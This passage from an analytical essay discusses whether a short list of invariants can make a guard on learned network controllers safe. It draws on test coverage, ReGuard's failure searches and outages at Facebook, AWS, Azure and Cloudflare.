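Xu and colleagues point out that high coverage is necessary for a good set of tests but not sufficient, because the tests must also require the right behaviour. A test that requires every visitor to be able to reach the payroll server would cover the relevant configuration lines just as well as one that forbids it. Coverage also applies only to lines that exist in the configuration, so if nobody wrote a line to block visitors, a coverage report would not show the omission.

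### Is a short list enough?

The evidence supports the objection that nobody will ever complete the list of invariants. Xu and colleagues note that industrial networks can have hundreds of thousands of lines of configuration, so engineers' understanding of them is bound to be incomplete. ReGuard kept finding new failures after its first set of rules had removed the worst ones. The Safeguard case suggests that a rule added to prevent one harm can make another possible.

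A possible reply is that the list does not need to be complete. Operators can tolerate many small failures and correct them afterwards, so the guard needs to prevent only the few outcomes that would be catastrophic. These are easier to list than their causes. A short list might require that:

- every site can reach at least one data centre;
- every important service name has at least one address;
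- engineers can still reach every router;
- protected systems stay isolated;
- no single change removes more than a fixed share of capacity.

The outages described earlier give this reply some support. Facebook's command disconnected every data centre from the backbone, the AWS clean-up left a service name without addresses, and the Azure request isolated a whole data centre. Each would have broken a rule on this list, although none of the rules is specific to the command or software fault that caused the outage. But Facebook's outage also involved a bug in its audit tool, so the list was not the main weakness in every case.

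This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to write the right rule after reading a report on the outage. The Cloudflare failure is also harder to cover, because an outcome belongs on the list only if the guard can predict it. An operator could require that the proxy software keep running, but a guard could not have deduced the crash from the contents of the file and would have had to load it on a test machine first.

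Small failures can also add up. If Sage ran on a million connections and a common type of link caused the 94 per cent loss, the total harm could exceed that of many outages, even though every site would remain reachable. An operator could add a rule that total traffic delivered must not fall by more than, say, 30 per cent within ten minutes. But no single proposal would break it, and traffic can fall that fast for harmless reasons, such as the end of a popular broadcast. The rule would work better as an alarm that switches control to the fallback than as a condition for approving proposals.

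The reply therefore succeeds only if operators claim less for the guard. With a short list, they can say only that the listed catastrophes will not happen as long as the other premises hold. To say that the learned controller is safe in general, or even that it works well, they need separate evidence from searches like ReGuard's, verification of the controller's neural network and monitoring in service.
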